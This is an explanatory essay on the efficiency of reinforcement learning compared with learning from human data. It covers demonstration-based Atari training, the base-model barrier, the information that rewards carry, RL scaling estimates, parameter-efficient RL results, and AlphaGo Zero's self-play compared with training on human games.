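Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used this method on an Atari game that was then notoriously hard for RL. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, use a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded a single game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and scored 71,500. The agent began practicing near the end of this recording.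 Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score over the remaining part, the training algorithm moved the starting point earlier.

The finished agent played from the beginning without the recording and scored 74,500. The best previously published result was 41,098, from a method that learned from YouTube videos, while two methods that explored without demonstrations had scored 3,706 and 6,600. The agent also went beyond the human game it started from, picking up diamonds the player had missed and using a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about.

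The demonstration removed the exponential search, but the agent still needed a lot of practice to learn each part of the game. Training took about 50 billion frames, or roughly 26 years of play at 60 frames a second, and used 128 graphics processors for two weeks. This was too much compute for Salimans and Chen to repeat the experiment and check how reliable the method was. When they made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

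### What a starting policy has to cover

Restarting in the middle of a task requires a simulator that can return to any situation, and a physical robot can't do this. Uchendu and colleagues avoid this requirement by using two policies. A guide, perhaps trained on demonstrations, acts for the first part of each episode, and then the learner takes over. At first the guide does nearly everything. As results improve, the learner takes over earlier and earlier, until it performs the whole task alone.

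Uchendu and colleagues prove that this makes the cost polynomial even with epsilon-greedy exploration, provided that the guide has enough coverage. Their condition is

```
how often the best policy visits a situation at a given step
------------------------------------------------------------  ≤  C
how often the guide visits it at that step
```

for every step and every situation. If C is 50, the guide reaches each situation on the best route at least one fiftieth as often as the best policy does. It does not have to take the right action once it gets there. After T samples, the learner's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of the order of

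```
C × H^(5/2) × S^(1/2) × A / T^(1/2)
```

where H is the length of the task, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. To keep the shortfall the same on a task twice as long, the learner would need about 32 times as many samples, if S and C do not change.

However, C may well change. On the 20-step lock, a guide that picks the right digit half the time reaches the last step about once in 520,000 attempts, so C is about 520,000. For a random guide, C would be 10^19. The guarantee is useful only if the guide already comes close to solving the task sometimes, a condition that is hard for human data to meet on long tasks.

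Simply loading a trained policy into an RL algorithm is not enough either, because many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is. When Uchendu and colleagues paired a reasonably good policy with an untrained critic, the critic's bad estimates made the policy lose what it had learned. With the gradual handover, 20 demonstrations were enough for a simulated arm to learn to pick up any object in 91% of attempts. A standard algorithm that received the same demonstrations only as additional training data scored 0%. With 200 demonstrations, both reached 92%, so the method of using human data mattered most when there was very little of it. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) develops the idea further, using a teacher mainly at the start of training and then phasing it out so that the learner can improve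 by itself.

A more helpful teacher can reduce the number of attempts further. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, consider a teacher who can estimate, in any situation, the future penalty for each action if the teacher took over afterwards. Their example is a tree of left and right turns with about a million situations, in which the learner finds out a route's penalty only at the end. The teacher's answer at the first fork rules out half the tree, the next rules out half of what remains, and about 20 answers identify the best route.

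Sun and colleagues measure the difference by regret, which is how much worse the learner does in total during training than the best policy. With S situations and n episodes, any RL algorithm has a regret of at least the order of √(S × n) on this tree. With the teacher, the regret is of the order of ln(S), which is about 14 for a million situations. But the tree is an especially favourable case for the teacher, and for tasks in general they prove only a polynomial advantage.

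Such a teacher provides much more than recorded demonstrations, because it can also advise the learner after a mistake that no expert would have made. In a test on parsing handwritten equations, the learner with the teacher got 92% of the links between symbols right. Imitation of recorded expert decisions reached 81%, imitation followed by RL 83%, RL alone 26%, and an untrained network about 15%. The teacher was a program with access to the correct answers, while in the same researchers' simulated control tasks it was a network trained by RL. These results therefore show the value of competent guidance, which need not come from people.

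For language models, the starting policy is the base model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that efficient exploration requires a form of coverage here too, meaning that the base model must already give good answers some probability.

### The base-model barrier

How much probability is enough depends on how accurate the final model has to be. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate this for a simplified language model. Each problem has one right answer, which is N tokens (pieces of text) long, and each token has k options. The model describes every possible next token by a list of numbers called features. It scores each token with a weighted sum of its features, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Training changes only the weights.

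They also make a margin assumption, which is that one fixed set of weights would solve every problem. With those weights, the right next token always scores at least γ higher than any wrong one, as long as the answer so far is correct. The features and the ideal weights have limited size, so γ measures how clearly the features separate right from wrong. The number of reward queries, meaning answers that somebody or something has to check, is then approximately

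```
starting from a base model:    (1/α + 1/ε) / γ²
starting from uniform guesses: (k^N + 1/ε) / γ²
```

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here α is the probability that the base model gives the right answer in one attempt, and ε is the error rate that the trained model may still have.

The formula follows from the way their algorithm handles each new problem:

1. The current model gives one answer. If it is right, the algorithm trains on it and goes to the next problem.
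2. If it is wrong, the algorithm tries up to about 1/α more answers. It draws each from the base model or at random, with equal chances, and trains on the first one that is right.

The model needs about 1/γ² corrections before it separates right from wrong reliably, and each correction takes about 1/α attempts. The 1/ε term covers the first answers, because when the model is wrong only once in 1/ε problems, the algorithm has to go through many problems to find the remaining mistakes.

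With γ = 0.1, ε = 5% and α = 1%, the formula gives 12,000 queries. A learner that starts by choosing uniformly among 10 options for each of 20 tokens needs 10^22 queries.

A real base model's α varies from problem to problem, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a likelihood quantile. When the problems are ranked from lowest α to highest, the likelihood quantile at ε is the α a fraction ε of the way up the ranking, and it replaces α in the formula. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance on 95% of the problems, but only a random guesser's chance, 10^-20, on the other 5%. Reaching an error rate of 10% takes relatively few queries, because the model can fail all of the harder problems and still meet that target. Reducing the error to 2% requires solving some of them, which takes about 10^22 queries, and this jump is called the base-model barrier.

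According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, no other method that learns from outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining cannot always avoid the problem either, because in the worst case a base model needs so many labelled examples to beat random chance on the hopeless problems that pretraining alone would nearly reach the target error.

A learner that starts with nothing faces the barrier on every problem, so this is not an argument against human data. The algorithm also draws half of its extra answers at random, so even a useless base model can only about double the number of attempts the search needs. In this theory, human data may not help with some problems, but it cannot do much harm as long as the learner also tries random answers.

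A small experiment showed the same pattern. The answers were 128 tokens long with 32 options per token, and the problems fell into 32 groups. On four groups, the base model's chance of a right answer was below 10^-12. After training with outcome rewards on about four million answers, that chance was still practically zero, although the model improved on groups where it had started with a reasonable chance.

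The theory assumes a linear model with frozen features, but RL changes the features of a real network. Practice on some problems might therefore produce features that make other problems solvable, and the theory cannot show whether this happens. Real problems also tend to have many acceptable answers, which raises α. On the other hand, the model gives even the uniform start features that separate right from wrong, which a network with random parameters would have to learn. The formula therefore leaves out part of the work of learning from scratch in the strict sense.

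### Rare demonstrations and the parity study

The theory implies that a few good demonstrations could be enough if they give the right behaviour a noticeable probability. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested this on parity in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The input is a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Theorists believe this is extremely hard for a network to learn from the inputs and final answers alone, because changing any one number reverses the answer. The task is easy if the network writes down the running product after every number.

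They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a mixture of 25% long examples, which included the running products, and 75% short ones, which contained only the answer. After about ten million examples of next-token prediction, the models still performed at chance, about 50%, when they always chose the most probable next token. The researchers then switched to RL, and accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction as many examples. The typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

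Pretraining had in fact already taught the models the long method. When they sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token, they used the long method 25% of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time they gave a short answer that was no better than a coin toss. The simplest RL method in the study keeps the correct answers and trains on them. If p is the share of long answers, all of them survive the selection, but only half of the short ones do. The new share is

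```
p_new = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)
```

so 25% becomes 40%, then 57%, then 73%. In odds, the ratio of long to short answers doubles in every round.

The model starts to choose the long method by default when p passes one third. A long answer always begins with the first input number, because that is the first running product, while a short answer begins with it by chance half the time. Among answers that begin this way, the long ones outnumber the short ones once p is greater than (1 − p)/2. Even if only 1% of the examples are long at first, six rounds raise p above one third. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that the whole procedure takes polynomial time, unless long examples are exponentially rare.

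RL failed when the model had not already learned a behavior for it to reinforce. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, where 10% of the pretraining examples were long, the models did not learn the long method during pretraining in any of three runs, and RL could not make up for it. On parity, RL also sometimes failed when it started too early.

The study compares next-token prediction with and without RL afterwards, but does not include RL from scratch. An untrained network would write all 50 running products correctly less than once in 10^15 attempts. If only the final answer counted, it would earn the reward half the time by guessing, but would learn almost nothing from those rewards about how to calculate a product. Learning was possible because the long examples demonstrated the intermediate steps. A program generated these examples, so a person did not have to write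 them.

### What can replace demonstrations

A process reward can make the combination lock easy without any demonstration. If a light comes on after every correct digit, the learner finds each digit in at most 10 tries and the whole code in at most 200. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the same holds in their model, where N × k replaces k^N in the formula if the learner can check after each token whether the answer is still correct. In the earlier example with 10 options and 20 tokens, the uniform start then needs about 22,000 queries instead of 10^22. In their experiment, process rewards also raised the success rate on the four groups where outcome rewards had not.

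A base model still helps, even if it can't produce a complete answer. It only has to give the right next token a reasonable probability when the answer so far is correct. If that probability is 50% for each token, the search needs about two tries per token rather than ten.

An accurate process reward is hard to get. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that one is available, in a setting where only a single sequence of tokens is right. In chess, a bonus for every captured piece would speed up early learning but could discourage a winning sacrifice. A learner with such a reward would need no human games but would depend on its designer's idea of progress.

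A curriculum, which mixes easy and hard problems or moves from easy to hard, can work with outcome rewards alone. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and a starting point on one of them. It must name the end of that chain and may write down intermediate points. An efficient model would follow the chain one link at a time, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

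If every training problem starts far from the end, the model wanders and jumps between the chains so often that it is about equally likely to finish on either one. It gets the reward about half the time, and stepping forward slightly more often barely changes its success rate, so RL has very little to reinforce. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the model then stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If a fixed share of the problems start near the end, one forward step can decide the outcome. The model then learns to step forward in a time that grows with the square of the length, and stepping forward also solves the long problems.

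They checked this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, on systems of equations that required different amounts of reasoning. They tested every model in the table on the same set of problems, all at difficulty 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Only difficulty 15 | 52.9% |
| Difficulties 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

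The last model had never practised on problems as hard as those in the test. However, training on only very simple problems also failed.

The proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues covers a single-layer linear transformer and assumes that, before RL begins, the model already steps forward more often than backward. It therefore does not show that easy problems can replace pretraining altogether. The easy problems also have to share a rule with the hard ones. For example, practice on short combination locks would not help with a long lock whose digits are unrelated to theirs.

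Self-play can provide a curriculum without anyone selecting the problems, because the opponent starts out as weak as the learner. While both are weak, one good move may decide a game, so a win is some evidence that the move was good.

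## How much can a learner take in from each unit of compute?

The number of attempts is only part of the cost. An attempt can take a few operations or many trillions, and it can teach the learner a great deal or almost nothing. One equation combines the two:

```
bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample
```

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A sample is one thing to learn from, such as the next token of a text or a complete episode with its reward. Critics of RL argue that it does badly on both factors, at least while the learner is still weak.

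### The right answer, or only right or wrong

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of France is" with one token. It can choose among 100,000 tokens, and training has not begun, so its pass rate p is 1/100,000. In pretraining it gets to see the right token, and the information in that is −log2(p), or about 16.6 bits. In RL it guesses a token and learns only whether the guess was right. On average this gives at most

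```
−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)
```

which is about 0.00018 bits. A correct guess would be worth 16.6 bits too, but it happens once in 100,000 tries, and each wrong guess rules out just one token.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from pass or fail, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
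| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On average, the right answer contains at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who knows the only right answer also knows whether a guess was right. The reward's figure is higher in the last row because the middle column gives the surprise at one particular answer, while the right-hand column averages over success and failure.

A learner that starts from scratch has to work down the table from the top. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of compute, as the trends in pretraining roughly suggest, a learner going from 1 in 100,000 to 100% would use four fifths of its compute below a pass rate of 10%. In RL the early part should take even longer, because the reward provides the least information there. Training is also erratic at low pass rates. At 1 in 1,000, about 90% of batches of 100 attempts contain no success,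 and in nearly all the others a single successful attempt determines the update. Self-play avoids much of this, since an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, where the result of a game is most informative.

### The length of an episode

In most RL on language models, answers are much longer than one token. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information for the whole response. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

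For pretraining, he starts with an upper limit of about 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token out of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Context then makes the next token fairly predictable, and he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of training.

For RL, Ord starts with DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and about 23,000 in a later version. At that length, RL provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such a task takes about a million output tokens, so RL provides less than 1 bit per million. Compared with 3 bits per token, RL therefore provides between 30,000 and 3 million times less information for the same number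 of tokens. The difference in computing time is probably larger still, because a model has to generate its own tokens one after another but can process existing text in parallel.

Ord's figure of 3 bits per token may be too high. He checks it against GPT-4's storage capacity, assuming about 10^12 parameters, or 3 × 10^13 bits, and 10^13 tokens of training data, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But this assumes that every bit of every parameter is usable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would store only 0.2 bits per token. The paper also puts the usual prediction loss of language models at around 1 bit per token. Using 0.2 instead of 3 reduces the smaller of Ord's two ratios from 30,000 to 2,000, which is still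 large enough to support his argument.

Ord adds several caveats of his own:

- These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training.
- A reward can give partial credit. In theory a 32-bit score could carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.
- Some bits are worth more than others. Success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is not worth much to anyone.

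His best guess at why RL still worked so well is that the shortage of information limits the range of abilities a system learns. RL can take a system far beyond human level at Go, or improve a language model at the mathematics it practises, but it may not bring the many unplanned abilities that came with each larger pretrained model. He gives examples but doesn't measure this range.

### Does RL also improve more slowly?

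RL on language models takes a lot of compute, and Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it also improves them slowly as compute grows. He compares it with inference compute, which a model uses to answer after training, mostly by writing a longer chain of reasoning. His main data come from charts OpenAI showed when it launched its reasoning models.

| What grew | By how much | AIME accuracy |
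| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference compute, o1 | 100-fold | about 20% to 80% |
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | about 33% to 66% |
| RL compute, o1 and then o3 | 10,000-fold | about 26% to 88% |

On these charts, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. Other charts fit this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same results with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on programming and science tests, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, although OpenAI has not published the size of the increase.

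This evidence is limited, and most of it comes from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord acknowledges that other developers keep their training curves secret, and infers that none of them does much better only from the similar quality of their models. The effects of the two kinds of compute are also hard to separate. In one comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, RL had enabled chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, so some of the benefit of inference compute is due to RL.

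Ord's comparison with pretraining is less certain. Two earlier studies estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. He calls this an educated guess.

He also writes that the slow improvement fits the low information content of rewards. There is an objection to this, which is that a constant inefficiency cannot make a curve less steep. If performance is a + b × log10(C), and each unit of RL compute teaches only a ten-thousandth as much, then

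```
a + b × log10(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log10(C)
```

The curve starts lower but rises just as fast. It would rise more slowly only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

This may well happen, because responses get longer. The average response of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A 100-fold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. That is enough to explain why the same gain would take 10,000 times as much compute instead of 100 times, but not why it would take 1,000,000 times as much. Models may also overfit when developers increase compute faster than they add new problems. Developers can reduce both effects by limiting response length and collecting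 more problems, so the slopes in Ord's charts need not be a permanent property of RL.

### Few bits, but about the right thing

If a reward contains so little information, it is strange that RL improves language models so quickly. A model can go from rarely solving a kind of problem to nearly always solving it within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Sometimes ten updates bring a clear gain, whereas ten updates of pretraining bring nothing comparable.

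Some researchers respond that bits from pretraining and bits from rewards carry different information. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token, including whether an author wrote "big" or "large", and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is correct. The adjustments that would help with a particular task are a small fraction of the total. A reward provides only one bit, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded. If these researchers are right, RL should work well when the base model needs only a few more bits of information to do the task, and it should improve the practised task a great deal and other tasks hardly at all.

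These researchers accept the arithmetic about bits and still conclude that RL cannot teach a language from scratch, because words, grammar and facts add up to far too much information. This would explain why RL on Atari games used to need so much practice. The program had to learn everything from the score, while a person who picks up such a game in minutes already knows how to see and act. It would also explain why developers often add mid-training, a further stage of next-token training on material that resembles the task. After mid-training, the model succeeds more often and RL has less to change.

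One questionable argument for this view is that imitating a model's own successful answers helps less than RL does, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. If the number of bits were decisive, imitation should do much better. But in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that sampling answers from the current model and training on the correct ones is itself a form of RL, which increases the logarithm of the pass rate. The model wrote all those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the answers were correct. If the two methods give different results, the cause must be something other than the amount of information, such as how much weight they put on hard problems or whether they also use the incorrect answers.

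The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* are better evidence. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. At rank 1, the corrections for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B contain 3 million parameters in total. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If RL teaches at most one bit per episode, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from these attempts, so the rank-1 corrections should be large enough to store what it learned.

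Thinking Machines Lab found that training rank-1 corrections with RL worked as well as training all the parameters. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank corrections eventually fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. The lab also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which by the same count gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. It predicts that a low-rank correction could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results.

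In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These numbers take up 26 bytes and control fixed random corrections throughout the network. The researchers tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Parameters trained | After RL | After imitating worked solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
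| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because repeated attempts reveal which features of an answer matter. The features that make answers succeed are repeatedly rewarded, while chance differences in wording cancel out. A single worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store them all.

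This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the result has limits. All the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. In another set of runs, whose baseline scores came from an earlier study, the Qwen model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised that to only 91.8%. The average over six tests of varying difficulty rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when every parameter was trainable. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

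Both experiments measure how small a change is enough to improve a pretrained model. They do not measure how much information each reward provides, and neither starts from a random network. We can therefore only infer that RL from scratch could not feasibly learn language, but a rough calculation supports this. An 8-billion-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 16 billion bits. Filling it at one bit per episode would take 16 billion episodes, about 3,000 times as many as R1-Zero had. Speaking a language may require much less information, but one bit per episode is the best case, reached at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the same amount of information takes about 5,500 times as many episodes.

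### Getting more out of each attempt

A value function estimates, at each point in an attempt, the probability that it will succeed. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for a pass-or-fail task, this number summarises everything about the attempt so far that helps to predict the result. If the estimate drops from 40% to 10% after one line of a proof, the training algorithm can discourage that line instead of the whole proof. It can also save compute by stopping hopeless attempts early. But the value function has to learn from the same rewards, so before the first success it can only predict failure at every point. For language models, developers have mostly had better results with GRPO, a simpler method that compares several answers to the same question.

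Process rewards do add information, if someone or something can judge the steps. They removed the exponential search from the combination lock, and *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves that they do the same for a simplified tree of reasoning steps, even if the only extra reward is for the part of an answer before the first error.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to choose it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary RL to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won, whereas the teacher grades each move. It cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a small model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while on-policy distillation raised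 it to 74.4% in 1,800. However, someone first had to train the teacher, and no teacher exists for a task that no model has yet mastered.

*SRPO* (2026) replaces the separate teacher with the model itself, after it has reflected on its attempt. The paper claims that distillation methods need 10 to 100 times fewer updates than RL with a single final reward. But the approach requires a model that can reflect usefully on its mistakes. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using sparse rewards to train the strongest available model to find better behaviour, then distilling that behaviour into a smaller model token by token.

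More feedback does not always help a learner more. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds a lot of noise in the teacher's scores and attributes most of the improvement to suppressing unlikely tokens rather than to the teacher's guidance. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) examined the tokens that teachers penalized most heavily. Most were correct but differed from the teacher's preferred wording, and only a small fraction were real mathematical errors. This supports the idea that many of the extra bits have little to do with success.

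MaxRL gets more out of the rare successes by changing how much they count. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that ordinary RL increases the average pass rate, whereas supervised training increases the average logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The logarithm gives hard problems more weight, because going from 1% to 2% is then worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. It can be written as a series:

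```
log p = − (1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − ...
```

The term with (1 − p)^k depends on the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. MaxRL uses one term for each attempt the model makes at a problem, so extra attempts bring the training goal closer to the logarithm.

MaxRL changes only the divisor in REINFORCE, the basic RL method. REINFORCE adds up the updates from all successful attempts and divides by the total number of attempts, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. If 2 out of 100 attempts succeed, each success counts 50 times as much as it does in REINFORCE, but if 80 succeed, each counts only 1.25 times as much.

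The most direct test used an image classifier, because its results could be compared with learning from the correct labels. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is right about once in a thousand tries. Starting from a low pass rate, REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many guesses per image. MaxRL used the same right-or-wrong feedback and, with enough guesses, came close to a classifier trained on the correct labels, though the extra guesses took more compute. So a lack of information in the rewards does not fully explain REINFORCE's failure here.

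In a test with a million small mazes, a model with 3 million parameters did better when trained with MaxRL on 4 attempts per maze than with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, on 128. GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16. But the model had first gone through a short supervised stage so that it would sometimes solve a maze. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters improved more slowly with MaxRL than with the other methods at first, but MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes through the problems. With two larger Qwen3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests.

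The largest figure, a gain of 2.3 to 19.2 times, measures how many fewer answers the finished Qwen3 models had to generate before one was right, assuming a perfect checker to pick it out. It does not measure savings in training. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE, GRPO and training on correct answers all increase some function of the pass rate, but they see no theoretical reason to prefer any of these functions. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum with all of them, so MaxRL's advantage lies in how quickly and reliably a limited model gets there.

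MaxRL also works only with pass-or-fail rewards, and it makes no update for a problem when every attempt fails. The proof in *LoRA Without Regret* shows why other policy gradient methods have the same difficulty. Each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on what the model did, and the reward affects only the number, so the number contains no information when every attempt earns the same reward.

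But Thinking Machines Lab adds that the limit of about one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradient. A learner that also predicts what it will observe next gets feedback constantly, whether or not it succeeds. A robot that drops a cup earns no reward, but it can learn how cups fall without any human data. The limit is therefore a strong argument against learning from rewards alone, but a much weaker one against learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's wider sense. Many observations, though, are irrelevant to the goal, as is also true of text. Where the rules of a task are known exactly, as in board games, a program can also search ahead from each position, so it can learn from every move rather than only from the final result.

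## What did the board-game programs show?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, is the clearest example of a program that learns from every move. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became much stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which had started from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, also reports a controlled comparison between learning from human games and learning by self-play.

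### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of who will win. Training begins with random parameters and repeats this loop:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the estimate goes into the average value of every move that led there.
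2. The program plays a move. Early in the game it chooses at random, in proportion to how many simulations tried each move. Later it plays the most-tried move.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network in two ways. The move probabilities become more like the shares of simulations from step 1, and the estimate of the winner becomes more like the actual result.
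5. The new network takes over self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current one.

Inside each simulation, the program chooses the move a with the largest value of

```
Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) the network's probability for it, N(a) the number of simulations that have tried it, N the total for all moves, and c a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. The program also adds random noise to the probabilities at the current position, so that every move has some chance of being tried.

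Suppose the network gives 60% to a move that captures a stone and 10% to a quiet defensive move. The search finds a strong reply to the capture, so the capture's average value falls. Of the 1,600 simulations, 300 end up following the capture and 1,100 the defence. The network's new training targets for these moves are therefore 19% and 69%, whichever player wins. The next search starts from better probabilities and can use its simulations to find other mistakes.

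Search also makes the finished program much stronger. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

### The comparison with human games

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and generated 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 in a match at the end of the run. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the match does not show how much difference the human data made. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games and found that two improvements each added about 600 Elo points.

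For a fairer, controlled comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server used mostly by amateurs. The player based on this network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In its discussion of the published curves, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says that the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one at about 20 hours, and that the human-trained player levelled off at about 3,500 points. The table shows how well the networks predicted professional games.

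| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the networks trained on human games, but predicted winners more accurately. The training settings may explain part of the advantage in predicting winners, because Silver and colleagues gave that task very little weight when training on human games, to avoid overfitting.

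AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played its own variations more often. However, it learned surprisingly late how to handle ladders, which are long chases across the board that human beginners learn early. So it could have learned some things sooner from human games, even though it eventually played better without them.

The experiment shows that imitating a fixed set of human games levels off below what self-play can reach, even with search. Because the human-trained player had no self-play training, the experiment does not test a system that imitates people first and then plays against itself.

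AlphaGo Master started from human games, continued with self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days with a network twice as deep as the first version's, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858 and won their match 89–11.

But Master differed from Zero in other ways too. Its network received handcrafted features of the position as well as the stones, and its search also used rollouts, fast games played to the end to help judge a position. By rough estimates, Zero used about twice as much training compute. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes Zero's method as more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. That may be true, but the 327-point gap cannot prove it. A proper test would retrain Master without the human games and change nothing else.

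### What "a few more hours" cost

Silver and colleagues conclude that pure RL takes "just a few more hours" than training on human games, but that compares time, not compute. At about 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, 4.9 million games of self-play required about 1.6 trillion network evaluations. The KGS collection that DeepMind used for the first AlphaGo contained about 30 million positions. If the collection used here was similar in size, self-play needed about 50,000 evaluations for every position in the human data.

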